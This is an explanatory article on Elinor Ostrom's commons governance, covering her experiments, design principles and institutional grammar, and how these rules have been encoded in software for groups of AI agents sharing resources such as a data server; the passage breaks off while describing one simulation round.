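# Commons governance and polycentric institutions for groups of AI agents

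## Shared resources, Ostrom's eight principles and polycentric governance

Commons governance is the set of arrangements by which people who depend on a shared resource decide who may use it, how much each may take and who maintains it. The field owes its modern form largely to Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. She and many colleagues collected case studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, and ran laboratory experiments. In many of the cases, users managed a shared resource well, sometimes for centuries, under rules they made and enforced themselves. Researchers have since applied her ideas to resources that machines share, such as radio spectrum, computing power and the open web, and to groups of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions towards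 a goal.

In this literature, an institution is the set of rules that people in a situation actually use, together with the means of enforcing them. The definition includes an unwritten custom among fishers if they hold each other to it, but excludes a statute that everyone ignores.

### What makes a resource common-pool

A common-pool resource is one from which it is costly to exclude users and in which one user's take leaves less for the others. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, listed lakes, irrigation systems, fishing grounds, forests, the stratosphere and, already then, the internet. Economists call the two properties excludability and subtractability. Crossing them gives four kinds of good:

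| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club goods: theatres, daycare centres |

In 1954 Paul Samuelson worked with only private and public goods, and James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, also a political scientist, completed the fourfold table in 1977 by adding the common-pool resource. They treated both properties in the table as matters of degree. For example, a lake with one access road is easier to close than an ocean.

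Most common-pool resources consist of a stock and the units it yields, as a fish population yields a yearly catch. Taking units is called appropriation, and contributing to the upkeep or supply of the resource is called provision. A group can fail at either. Farmers, for example, may draw too much water from a canal, or they may all leave the silt for someone else to clear. A forest is a common-pool resource whether it is owned by a government, a company, a village or nobody.

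### Hardin's pasture

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin describes a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, and one more cow is worth 100 to its owner but destroys grass worth 150, a loss spread evenly over all ten. Each herder gains 100 and loses only 15 by adding a cow, so all ten add one. Each then loses 15 for every one of the ten new cows, or 150 in total, and ends up 50 worse off than before. No herder has made a mistake, but none can fix the situation by holding back alone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which classifies ways to hold data, models and computing power in common, quotes Hardin's conclusion that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

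Policy makers drew two remedies from this. One is for a central authority to take charge of the pasture, limit grazing and punish those who exceed the limit. The other is to divide the pasture into private plots, so that each herder bears all the losses from overgrazing his own. Both remedies come from outside the group because they rest on the assumption that the herders cannot change their own rules.

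Ostrom's tradition objects mainly to that last assumption. As Garrido-Merchán explains, Hardin modelled open access, in which anyone may enter and no rule limits the take. Most of the old village commons had a known group of users, who kept others out and had rules about how much each could take. Ostrom studied whether such groups can make rules and keep them, both in the laboratory and in the field.

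### The appropriation game

With the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, Ostrom turned the problem into a game that they could solve on paper and then run with people playing for money. Eight players each hold *e* tokens in every round. A token placed in an outside market earns a safe 5, like a wage in a local factory. A token placed in the pool earns a share of whatever the pool yields, and with *X* tokens in it altogether the pool yields 23*X* − 0.25*X*². A player who puts in *x* tokens therefore receives

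5(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)(23*X* − 0.25*X*²).

Each token in the pool would earn 5 elsewhere, so the group's surplus from using the pool is 23*X* − 0.25*X*² − 5*X*, or 18*X* − 0.25*X*². One more token adds 18 − 0.5*X*, which falls to zero at *X* = 36, where the surplus peaks at 324. If the players invest equally, each invests 4.5 tokens.

A player who cares only about her own payoff maximizes her share of the surplus, *x*(18 − 0.25*X*). One more token adds 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* to that share, because she counts the loss on her own other tokens but ignores the loss on the other seven players' tokens. She invests until this gain is zero. With eight identical players *X* is 8*x*, so 18 = 2.25*x* and each invests 8 tokens, 64 in all. The surplus is then 128, about 40% of the best possible. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which no player gains by changing only her own choice.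 At 72 tokens the surplus would be zero.

If all eight players keep an agreement to invest 4.5 tokens each, each earns a surplus of 40.5. A player who breaks it by investing 10 while the others still invest 4.5 earns about 76. If she invests 20, she earns 102.5 and the others fall to about 23 each. The number of tokens each player holds therefore matters a good deal for whether agreements last, even though the equilibrium investment is 8 tokens each whether players hold 10 or 25.

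In experiments with both versions, according to Ostrom, groups with 10 tokens each captured 37% of the maximum on average, close to the predicted 40%. Groups with 25 tokens each captured −3%, slightly worse than leaving the pool alone. The theory predicted individual behavior less well, as hardly anyone invested 8 tokens. Players used rules of thumb, such as putting more into the pool whenever it had paid more than the outside return in the previous round, so investment climbed until the yield crashed, fell back, and climbed again. In 1997 Peter Deadman gave artificial agents similar rules of thumb and the same task. They produced the same cycles and the same gap between the 10-token and 25-token versions, though the exact results depended on which rules he gave them.

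### Covenants and swords

In the baseline game, players cannot talk or punish one another, though people in a real fishing village can do both. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) added communication and punishment to the game, separately and together. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought covenants without the sword were mere words. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could fine each other but not talk, and some could talk once and then fine each other. Standard game theory predicts no change in any of these treatments, because promises aren't binding and a player who pays to punish a cheat bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit.

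The yields that Ostrom reported are far from that prediction. They are shares of the maximum surplus:

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 10 | 37% | |
| Invest only | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | |
| Fine one another, no talk | 25 | 39% | gain wiped out |
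| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Design and adopt their own covenant | 25 | 93% | about 90% |
| Have that option and not agree on one | 25 | 56% | |

In the talking treatment, players left their terminals after ten silent rounds, sat in a circle, agreed on a plan and went back to decide in private. They learned the group's total after each round but never who had invested what. Even so, they broke the agreement in only 19 of 368 decisions (5%) in the 10-token version, and in 13% of decisions in the 25-token version, where cheating paid better. Players who suspected a cheat could only scold the whole group ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and Ostrom found that this often worked.

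In the fining treatment, a player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. Players did this often, especially when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined those who had invested most in the pool. Some fines look like blind revenge, though, because players who had been fined then fined low investors they suspected of being responsible. When players had no agreement about what deserved punishment, fining cost about as much as it gained.

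The last two rows come from a follow-up in which the researchers called back experienced players and let each group decide whether to have fines, how large they should be, and how much everyone should invest. Four of the six groups adopted a covenant, which their members broke in 4% of decisions. The two groups without one had a defection rate of 42%.

The covenant may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison covers only six groups and the four that reached agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players had also played the game before. In the fining treatment, the experimenters also reported each player's investment, which they did not do in the silent baseline, and this amounts to free and perfect monitoring. The finding about talk is better supported. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) is a news report on a later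 experiment by researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, in which players moved avatars around a screen to gather tokens from a shared field. According to the headline, talk again did more than punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a public-goods game with nonlinear payoffs. Peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without talk, but non-binding agreements worked well.

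Juan-Camilo Cárdenas took a version of the laboratory game to rural schoolhouses in Colombia, where more than 200 people who used local forests decided how much to harvest. Their choices broadly matched those of students in the lab. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), also drew on a variant he ran with two colleagues. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while in five others the experimenters announced a rule limiting everyone to the harvest that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Players under the rule harvested more than players who had only talked.

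### Eight design principles

The field side of the work began with other people's case studies. Ostrom's team screened more than 500 of them to find a small set with comparable information, and ended with 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. She expected to run statistics on this material and learn which rules go with success. The rules defeated her. The team found 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about how users may share out the take, and what worked at one site failed at another. On a sabbatical in Bielefeld in 1988 she gave up on specific rules and looked for broader regularities, things that the long-lived systems had and the failed ones lacked. *Governing the Commons*, her book of 1990, sets out eight of them, which she called design principles:

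1. The boundaries are clear. People know who may use the resource and where it ends. In the Maine lobster fishery of the 1980s the state did not cap the number of licences, but a newcomer could fish only if a local community accepted him, and each community kept to its own waters.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more. In the Swiss village of Törbel a household could send to the summer pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter, which tied its use of the shared grass to its own land and labour.
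3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. Farmers who run their own irrigation systems in Nepal hold annual meetings at which they work out and revise their agreements.
4. Someone watches the resource and its users, and the watchers either are users or answer to them. In a comparison of 178 groups of forest users, foresters rated the forest denser where the group did more monitoring.
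5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or more serious violations, which is what the literature calls graduated sanctions. In Japanese mountain villages with shared woodland, a villager whom the patrol caught cutting out of season might owe the patrol some saké, while a persistent offender risked ostracism.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. The farmers of the canals around Valencia take theirs to a water court that meets on Thursdays at the cathedral door, hears both sides aloud and decides on the spot.
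7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organize. Around James Bay in Quebec, outside trappers came with the railways in the 1920s, indigenous communities lost control of their territories and beaver numbers fell. The beaver recovered after the government recognized those territories and made customary hunting law enforceable.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, governance comes in layers, with local bodies inside bigger ones. On the California coast, cities, water companies and oil firms were pumping a groundwater basin so hard that seawater entered it. They met monthly in an association of their own, went to court over their shares, and then had the legislature and local voters create a special district to refill the basin.

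Failed government takeovers also support the seventh principle. Ostrom described how many developing countries nationalized land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local arrangements lost their legal standing, and governments had neither the money nor the staff to monitor the resources they had taken over. The state officially governed the forests, but in practice anyone could take from them, which is the situation Hardin had described. Researchers have documented the damage in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa.

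None of the fishers or irrigators had these principles in mind, and Ostrom never claimed that they did. In the published version of her lecture, she conceded that the word "design" had confused many readers and that "best practices" might have been a better term. The principles describe what lasting arrangements tend to look like, not how a group develops them, and people who know the place still have to make the actual rules.

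### Rules about rules

Ostrom's *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) analyzes rules at three levels, each shaping the one below it. Operational rules govern daily use, such as whose turn it is to draw water or which mesh size a net must have. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules and by what procedure. Constitutional rules determine who may set that procedure.

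The laboratory covenants illustrate the three levels of rules. How many tokens to invest and how much a fine costs are operational rules. The group agreed on them through discussion, which is collective choice. The experimenters made the constitutional decision to allow that discussion. In the baseline game, where players cannot communicate, they have no collective-choice rules, and they overuse the pool. Principle three concerns collective choice, and principle seven largely concerns the constitutional level, where a government decides whether users may organize. A group could therefore have sensible limits and good monitoring but lack the means to fix either when the fish move or the price changes.

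Rules can also be sorted by what they act on. Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, which describes a situation by its actors, the physical resource, the surrounding community and the rules in use. It distinguishes seven kinds of rule. Boundary rules determine who enters, and position rules determine what roles exist. Choice rules (authority rules in the older papers) cover what someone in a role may do, and information rules cover what people learn and whom they may talk to. Scope rules set which outcomes are allowed, aggregation rules set how individual choices combine into a group decision, and payoff rules set who gains or loses. In the experiments, letting players talk changed an information rule, and allowing fines changed both the choice and payoff rules. In separate work, Ostrom and Sue Crawford split individual rules into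 standard grammatical parts.

The scheme also explains why the effects of a rule change are hard to predict. Ostrom gave the example of a group that tightens its boundary rule and admits fewer users. Fewer people can then break the limits, but fewer can notice a violation or help pay for a guard, and the harm from each violation falls on fewer people. Whether the change helps depends on all these effects together, and in her view users mostly find out by trying.

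### Many centres of decision

The idea of polycentric governance is older than the design principles and began with cities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word polycentric for an order with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They were disagreeing with American reformers of the 1950s, who thought the dozens of overlapping municipalities, water boards and police forces in metropolitan areas were chaotic and should be replaced by a single government. They added that such an area works as a system to the extent that its units take account of one another, by competing, signing contracts, or turning to a common body to settle disputes. Observers have to check whether a given area does so.

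Elinor Ostrom tested the case for polycentric governance by studying police departments. In the 1970s, her teams compared forces in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere, and found no case in which a large centralized department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that areas did best when many independent departments worked on the street and only a few producers ran radio communications and crime laboratories. This is because patrolling depends on knowing a neighbourhood, while a laboratory is expensive and can serve everyone equally well from a distance. The finding is probably the most useful in the early polycentric literature, because it suggests deciding whether to centralize separately for each task.

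Fisheries and forests raised the same issue in another form. Ostrom thought that fully independent local groups would not be enough, even if local users are good at finding rules that suit their own stretch of coast. Many groups trying different rules in parallel will find combinations that a central office would miss. But isolated groups struggle to settle conflicts with each other, pay for science, or govern something the size of an ocean or the atmosphere, and larger bodies can also monitor the local ones. She argued for overlapping levels with no single director at the top. Her 2009 lecture, whose title includes "Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems", brought together the studies of cities and of natural resources. The eighth design principle, on nesting, connects the two, although nesting is different from polycentricity. Neighbouring water districts can be polycentric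 without any layers, while a strict hierarchy has layers but no independent centres.

### How well the principles hold up

The most direct test is a 2010 review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, an earlier version of which Ostrom used. They examined more than 100 studies that assessed the principles against particular cases. About two-thirds supported the claim that robust systems follow most of the principles and failed ones do not. In some of the others, researchers had interpreted the principles very rigidly and found that successful groups were more flexible. The reviewers also found that three principles each combined two ideas, and Ostrom adopted their proposal to split them. The revised list separates the boundary of the user group from the boundary of the resource, the fit of rules to local conditions from the match between costs and benefits, and the monitoring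 of users from the monitoring of the resource.

Two-thirds is good support for a list that one person distilled from a few dozen cases, but it does not show which principles matter most. In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined which principles occurred together in the successes among 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Fit with local conditions and proportion between costs and benefits mattered in all three. The importance of other principles depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays put. An earlier study of 152 forests by Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal also suggests that the resource matters. The forests most likely to regenerate were small or medium-sized, had low commercial value, fed few people directly, and had strong local enforcement and collective effort. Only the last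 two conditions are institutional, and some groups have a resource that is easier to look after.

Comparisons of ownership give similarly mixed results. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam found that farmer-run irrigation systems were in better repair, supported larger harvests and delivered more water to the farmers at the far end than government-run ones, after adjusting for differences in terrain. Many of the farmers' systems were made of mud, stones and timber, while the government systems used concrete and iron. In forests, though, ownership type explains little. A comparison of 163 forests found no statistical difference in density between officially protected areas and the others. In several of these studies, forests tended to be in better condition where local people watched them and had a say in their rules.

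Nearly all of this evidence is observational. Communities whose members trust each other may be more likely both to adopt sensible rules and to look after their forest, in which case some of the rules' apparent effect is due to trust. Few experiments have tested the principles as a set. Smith (2023), in the master's thesis *Self-Governance in a CPR Game*, tested them in a board game with three groups, too few to settle anything. The experiments on talk and fines provide much stronger evidence, but they cover only a few of the eight principles.

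Ostrom, Gardner and Walker found substantial support for the standard prediction of overuse where people do not know one another and cannot communicate effectively, and so cannot build agreements or sanctions. In her lecture, Ostrom also warned against being "overly optimistic" about other situations, since many groups have struggled and failed. She was just as wary of treating her own findings as a recipe, because state control, privatization and decentralization can all fail. Decentralization is the policy closest to her results, but when governments have given control to local officials and users without telling them what was going on, forests that had been stable sometimes began to disappear.

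## Writing the rules of a commons in a form machines can read

The eight players in Ostrom's laboratory could state a covenant in a sentence or two because they had just talked it over and knew what they meant. A program that applies a rule, or predicts how agents will behave under it, needs to be told whom the rule covers, what they must do, when, and what happens if they don't. Ostrom's tradition offers two tools for this. The IAD framework describes the situation a rule acts on, and the institutional grammar breaks the rule's wording into parts. Both were first meant to help people study policy, and computer scientists have since tried to turn them into software.

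The rule "agents may send at most 100 requests an hour, or lose access for a day" might protect a public data server that agents from many companies use. Each request takes up capacity that others then lack, and keeping anyone out is hard because a new account takes seconds to open. The server's capacity is therefore a common-pool resource.

### The situation around the rule

The framework's basic unit is the action situation, any setting in which participants in certain roles choose actions that together produce an outcome. Three groups of outside conditions shape it: the resource (here, how many requests the server can answer), the community (how many agents there are and whether their owners know one another) and the rules. An analyst predicts how participants will behave under these conditions, judges the outcome by a standard such as efficiency or fairness, and looks for something to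 change if the outcome is poor. *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2022) points out that the resource and the community are more or less fixed in the short run, so the remaining option is to change the rules.

Each of the framework's seven rule types governs one part of an action situation. In a chapter of *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom and Sue Crawford worked out what happens to each part when no rule covers it.

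| Part of the situation | Type of rule | On the shared server | If there is no such rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Boundary | Only registered accounts may connect | Anyone may enter |
| Roles | Position | Client, administrator, appeal panel | Everyone has the same role |
| Actions | Choice | A client may send up to 100 requests an hour | Anyone may do whatever is physically possible |
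| How actions combine | Aggregation | Two of three panel members must agree to lift a suspension | Everyone acts alone |
| Information | Information | Every client can see the server's current load | Anyone may tell anyone anything |
| Costs and benefits | Payoff | A client over the limit loses a day's access | People keep what they can take and defend |
| Possible outcomes | Scope | Load may not exceed 80% of capacity | Any physically possible outcome may occur |

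Together, the defaults in the last column describe a situation close to Hardin's pasture. The table also shows that the example sentence contains more than one rule. The limit is a choice rule, and the penalty is a payoff rule that also changes, for a day, who can take part.

The framework leaves out some things that people call rules. Instructions ("retry after ten seconds") and precepts ("be considerate") guide a participant's choice within a situation, while regulations and the laws of nature determine the situation itself. A line in an agent's prompt asking it to go easy on the server is a precept. A gateway that refuses the 101st request changes what the agent can do, regardless of its prompt.

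### The five parts of a rule

Crawford and Ostrom published their institutional grammar in 1995. It divides a statement into five parts, whose initials give it the name ADICO:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement covers | Agents that use the server |
| Deontic | Whether they must, may or must not act | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Send more than 100 requests |
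| Conditions | When, where and how it applies | Within one hour |
| Or else | The consequence of not complying | Lose access for a day |

The original sentence has "may" where the table has "must not". "May" grants permission, and nobody can break a permission, so the restriction comes from "at most". A person understands the limit without noticing the difference, but a program that treats "may" as the deontic would have nothing to enforce.

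The grammar also separates three kinds of statement by the parts they have. "Agents send at most 100 requests an hour" has attributes, an aim and conditions. It is a shared strategy, which agents follow because it suits them, perhaps because the server slows down above that rate. "Agents must not send more than 100 requests an hour" adds a deontic, "must not", and is a norm. Adding "or lose access for a day" makes it a rule. Crawford and Ostrom require that the group decided on this consequence beforehand, so a vague threat is not enough, and that another norm or rule makes someone responsible for imposing it.

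*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a conference paper on telling norms from rules, disputes the last distinction, arguing that outside mere routine one can always assume some "or else". For example, if an agent floods the server without breaking a formal rule, other companies may still stop dealing with its owner. The objection is fair for human communities, where disapproval is a real penalty. The distinction is easier to make for software, since a program either contains a penalty or doesn't.

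### Nesting the monitor and the appeal

If the penalty requires someone to impose it, "lose access for a day" is really a second statement with its own actor and its own deontic. Institutional Grammar 2.0 builds this in. Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, treat the "or else" as a link between two statements, one describing the conduct that someone monitors and the other what follows from a breach. They call this vertical nesting, and it can go on for as many levels as needed. For the server:

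1. Clients must not send more than 100 requests within one clock hour,
2. or else the administrator must suspend the client for 24 hours,
3. or else the users' council may replace the administrator.

The appeal needs statements of its own:

4. The owner of a suspended client may appeal to the panel within six hours.
5. If an owner appeals, the panel must decide within two hours,
6. or else the administrator must restore access.

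The condition in Statement 5 contains another statement ("an owner appeals"), which Frantz and Siddiki call component-level nesting. They use horizontal nesting to join statements with AND, OR or XOR (either but not both). "The administrator must count requests and publish the counts" becomes two statements joined by AND, so that someone can check each duty separately.

The new version also adds a separate part for the object, which is the receiver of the action, and splits conditions into two kinds. An activation condition determines when a statement applies ("if an owner appeals"), and an execution constraint limits how the action happens ("within two hours"). The new version also adds constitutive statements, which define something instead of telling anyone what to do. The server rule needs at least two of these. The first defines a request as any call that reaches the server, whether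 or not the server answers it. The second defines all accounts with the same owner as one client. Without the second, an owner with ten accounts could send 1,000 requests an hour and break no rule.

Coders can choose how far to go. IG Core only splits a statement into its parts, IG Extended breaks up the nested parts as well, and IG Logico adds labels for what a part does, such as "sanction". Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, describes software that reads a notation for all three. Statements 1 and 2 look like this:

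```
A(client) D(must not) I(send) Bdir(more than 100 requests)
Cex(within one clock hour),
O{Cac{if A(administrator) I(observes) Bdir(violation)},
  A(administrator) D(must) I(suspend) Bdir(client) Cex(for 24 hours)}
```

A stands for the attributes, D for the deontic, I for the aim, Bdir for the direct object, Cac for the activation condition, Cex for the execution constraint and O for the "or else". The parser checks that the brackets are complete and produces a table or a tree diagram. A person has to mark up the sentence first, and the parser cannot assess whether the rule is good.

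### Turning the rules into a game

Montes and colleagues went further by computing what a set of rules leads to. In their Action Situation Language (ASL), a user describes the agents, the facts about the resource and the rules as logic programs in three separate files. A game engine then builds a tree of every possible sequence of moves, with the payoffs at the end of each branch, which standard game theory can solve. They wrote every rule in the form "if … then … where …" instead of using ADICO, because ADICO wasn't designed for machines to read.

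Each rule also has a priority number. Rules with priority 0 describe the situation before anyone regulates it, and a rule with a higher number overrides those below it. A community can therefore add a proposed rule, solve the game again and compare the results before deciding whether to adopt it.

ASL has two ways to forbid something, and the server rule could use either:

```
rule(server, choice, 1,
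  if role(A, client) then ~can(A, send)
  where [sent(A, N), {N >= 100}]).

rule(server, control, 1,
  if does(A, send)
  then [suspended(A) withProb 0.6, unnoticed(A) withProb 0.4]
  where [sent(A, N), {N >= 100}]).
```

Here sent(A, N) means that agent A has already sent N requests this hour, which another rule would have to count. The first version makes the 101st request impossible, as a gateway would. The second leaves it possible but adds a 60% chance of suspension. Suppose exceeding the limit is worth 40 to an agent and a day's access is worth 100. The expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the agent complies. If the administrator caught fewer than 40% of breaches, the agent would exceed the limit.

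Montes and colleagues tried the language on three games. In a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the players defect throughout and earn 9 each. A rule against defecting more than twice in a row raises this to 12 each.

The second game, from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, is about monitoring. A player who cheats gains 3, and each of the others loses 1. A monitor notices the cheating 60% of the time and can then punish the cheat, in which case the cheat loses 9 and the monitor loses 2. In equilibrium, the monitor does nothing and the first player cheats. Adding a second monitor, who can punish the first for neglect with the same losses, doesn't change the outcome, because the second monitor does nothing either. Statement 3 in the server rules has the same weakness, since it works only if the council has some reason to act against a lazy administrator.

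In the third game, from Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, two fishers choose between a good spot, worth 10, and a poor one, worth 5. Moving between spots costs 2 and losing a fight costs 6. With no rules, the probability of a fight is just over half. If the first to arrive owns the spot, the fighting stops, but both boats race for the good spot. Racing is worthwhile even for the slower fisher, who wins 38% of the time and otherwise moves to the poor spot for 5 − 2 = 3. That averages 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 3 = 5.66, more than the 5 from going straight to the poor spot. If one fisher, chosen at random, may instead announce a spot in advance and is guaranteed it, the announcer takes the good spot and the other goes straight to the poor one. The pair then earns 15 in total, instead of the 13 they earn when both race.

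These results depend on how the players decide. Montes and colleagues let the user plug in any model of decision-making, but all their examples use the Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium failed to predict behavior in Ostrom's experiments on fines, and an engine based on it would probably have predicted that fines were pointless for her groups. Whether it would predict the behavior of AI agents any better is an empirical question.

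The computation needed to build the tree also grows exponentially with the number of agents, rules and rounds. Two agents with two actions each have 64 possible histories over three rounds, while ten agents have more than a billion. The language has only four types of rule. Control rules take the place of aggregation, payoff and scope rules, and there are no information rules, although letting people talk was the change that helped most reliably in Ostrom's laboratory experiments. The engine fixes the participants and their roles before play begins, so it cannot remove a suspended client halfway through. The rule's author would have to take away all of the client's actions instead.

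ASL's examples all concern operational rules, the lowest of Ostrom's three levels. King (2016) worked on the higher levels in his Delft doctoral thesis, *Governing Governance*. His program checks whether a lower-level set of rules complies with a higher one, as national law must comply with a European directive, and finds the smallest changes that would fix a breach. It also covers rules about changing rules. For example, a parliament's vote counts as a change in the law only if the existing law provides for it. Other projects have written commons rules in the Event Calculus (a logic of events and their effects over time), as Python code or as smart contracts.

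### Simulating instead of solving

Agent-based models avoid the rapid growth of the game tree by simulating particular runs. MAIA, which Amineh Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2013, generates a runnable simulation from a description of an action situation, entered in a web application with its rules in ADICO form. The modeller has to specify how the agents decide, and Montes and colleagues object that this must be redone for every simulation. That is less of a drawback where the equilibrium predicts behavior poorly anyway. In earlier models of shared resources, agents built their own strategies and norms from a fixed set of attributes, aims and conditions. Those models had no "or else" component, so they produced no rules as the grammar defines them.

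*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) combines the two approaches and adds language models. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers simulate agents with different strategies, record what each earns, and analyze the resulting payoffs as a game. This allows more varied agents than a full game tree, but the equilibrium covers only the strategies the researchers included.

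### Getting rules out of documents

All of these tools need rules that someone has already broken into their parts. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to apply the grammar to legislation, coding two pieces of US law by hand. Historians of European commons had an even longer job. According to *Easily accessible small LLMs in historical studies* (2025), they transcribed each handwritten rule book, translated it into modern English and split every block of text into separate rule statements. They found that commons which needed less regulatory activity lasted longer, but few projects can do this much work.

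Language models have greatly reduced the work of coding rules. Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* that a model could match a human coder on political texts when given the same detailed codebook. *Advancing Text Analysis for Nonprofit Research* presents a classifier trained to code nonprofit law by the institutional grammar and reports strong accuracy against manual coding. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) uses the grammar to extract roles, actions and deontics from the governance documents of software projects.

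However, high overall scores can mislead. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) tested models on a related task, finding specified items in privacy policies. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model extracts something wrong or misses something. The best models scored about 0.9 or higher on most tasks, but only about 0.5 to 0.7 on passages that contained something to find. Much of their overall score came from correctly reporting that a passage contained nothing. They rarely invented items, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-4o, may well do better.

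A small error also does more damage in a rule than in a summary. If a model gets each of the five parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole rule right only 59% of the time. A person would need to check each rule before a program enforced it.

### Vague words, unwritten rules and judgement

"Clients must not place an excessive load on the server" splits into the grammar's parts, but ASL would reject it until someone replaced "excessive" with a test that is either true or false, such as N ≥ 100. That test ignores the size of requests, though a hundred tiny ones do no harm and a hundred huge ones might bring the server down. Because statement 1 counts by the clock hour, an agent can also send 100 requests at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00 without breaking it. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*,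 describe this as a general weakness of rules in software, which is extremely literal in monitoring compliance and copes badly with unforeseen situations. A language-model agent can apply the word "excessive" to a case, but two such agents may apply it differently, and then clients can't know in advance what is allowed.

Written rules can also be the wrong ones to code. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023), which applies Ostrom's framework to teams that work with AI, notes that the framework concerns rules in use, which people learn on the ground and may never write down. For example, the administrator might never suspend a hospital's agents, and every client might know it. A model that reads the server's terms of service would miss this even if it parsed them accurately, and the game built from its output would have the wrong payoffs. The suspension records would be a better source, if the administrator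 keeps them.

Judgement is the hardest part to code. Statements 4 to 6 set who may appeal, how long the panel has and what happens if it is late, but they cannot determine whether a client went over the limit by honest mistake or whether an emergency excused it. The sensible course is to code the procedure and give the decision to a named role, much as the farmers around Valencia do with their water court. The rules will also need changing, since nobody foresees every case. Frey and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build in a constitutional layer from the start, with procedures for the people affected to change the rules. On the server, this would mean further statements setting who may raise the limit of 100, and by what vote.

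## Six of Ostrom's principles as a running program

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wrote rules like those for the shared server, but for programs that share a divisible resource, and ran simulations to see how long the resource lasted. They had in mind networks without a central controller, such as cars that exchange data on the road or households that pool electricity. Decisions in such networks come too fast for a human operator, and some programs will break the rules, by accident or on purpose. Pitt and colleagues therefore cared more about finding a way of dividing the resource that would last than about dividing it perfectly at any one moment.

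Pitt and colleagues formalized the first six of Ostrom's principles, from clear boundaries to conflict resolution. The simulation contains no outside authority that could deny the group's right to organize, so the seventh principle holds automatically and the experiments cannot test it. The eighth, on nesting, doesn't apply to a simulation with only one institution, but they attached an institution's name to every rule so that later versions could have several institutions.

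### Acts that count and acts that don't

They wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world through events, which happen at a moment, and fluents, which are properties that keep their value until an event changes it. For example, when a gatekeeper admits agent *a*, "*a* is a member" becomes true and stays true until another event, such as an exclusion, makes it false. Given a dated list of events, a program can compute who holds which role and which rules are in force at any time.

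The second ingredient is institutional power. A registrar who pronounces two people married makes them married, while a wedding guest who says the same words does not. The difference comes from the registrar's role. In the same way, every agent in the simulation can physically take units from the pool, but only some agents can make a demand that counts. In simplified notation:

```
A has the power to demand units from institution I at time T if
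    A is a member of I at T, and
    A has not yet made a demand in this round, and
    A's sanction level in I is 0 at T
```

A demand from any other agent has no effect. Power also differs from permission. In one version of the rules, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member, but has permission to do so only after the member's sanctions reach a threshold. An earlier exclusion would take effect but break the rules.

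There are four roles. Members demand units, vote and appeal. The gatekeeper admits applicants and excludes members, although some passages assign exclusion to the monitor. The monitor, who must also be a member, reports the level of the pool and what others take. The head calls votes, allocates units, imposes sanctions and decides appeals.

The head must also grant a demand when the current sharing rule entitles a member to the units, and must announce the result that the votes produce. The published axioms include no penalty for a head that fails to do either, and they take the head's appointment as given. They cover the operational and collective-choice levels of Ostrom's scheme but not the constitutional level.

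### One round, and one offender

With all six principles switched on, each round goes as follows:

1. The head opens a ballot on how to share the pool. Under "queue", it fills demands in order until the units run out. Under "ration", each agent that asks gets an equal share, or its full demand if that is smaller. Members typically vote for queue when the pool is more than three-quarters full and for ration otherwise, and the option with the most votes wins.
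2. Members demand units.
3. The head allocates them.
4. Agents take units from the pool, and some take more than their allocation.
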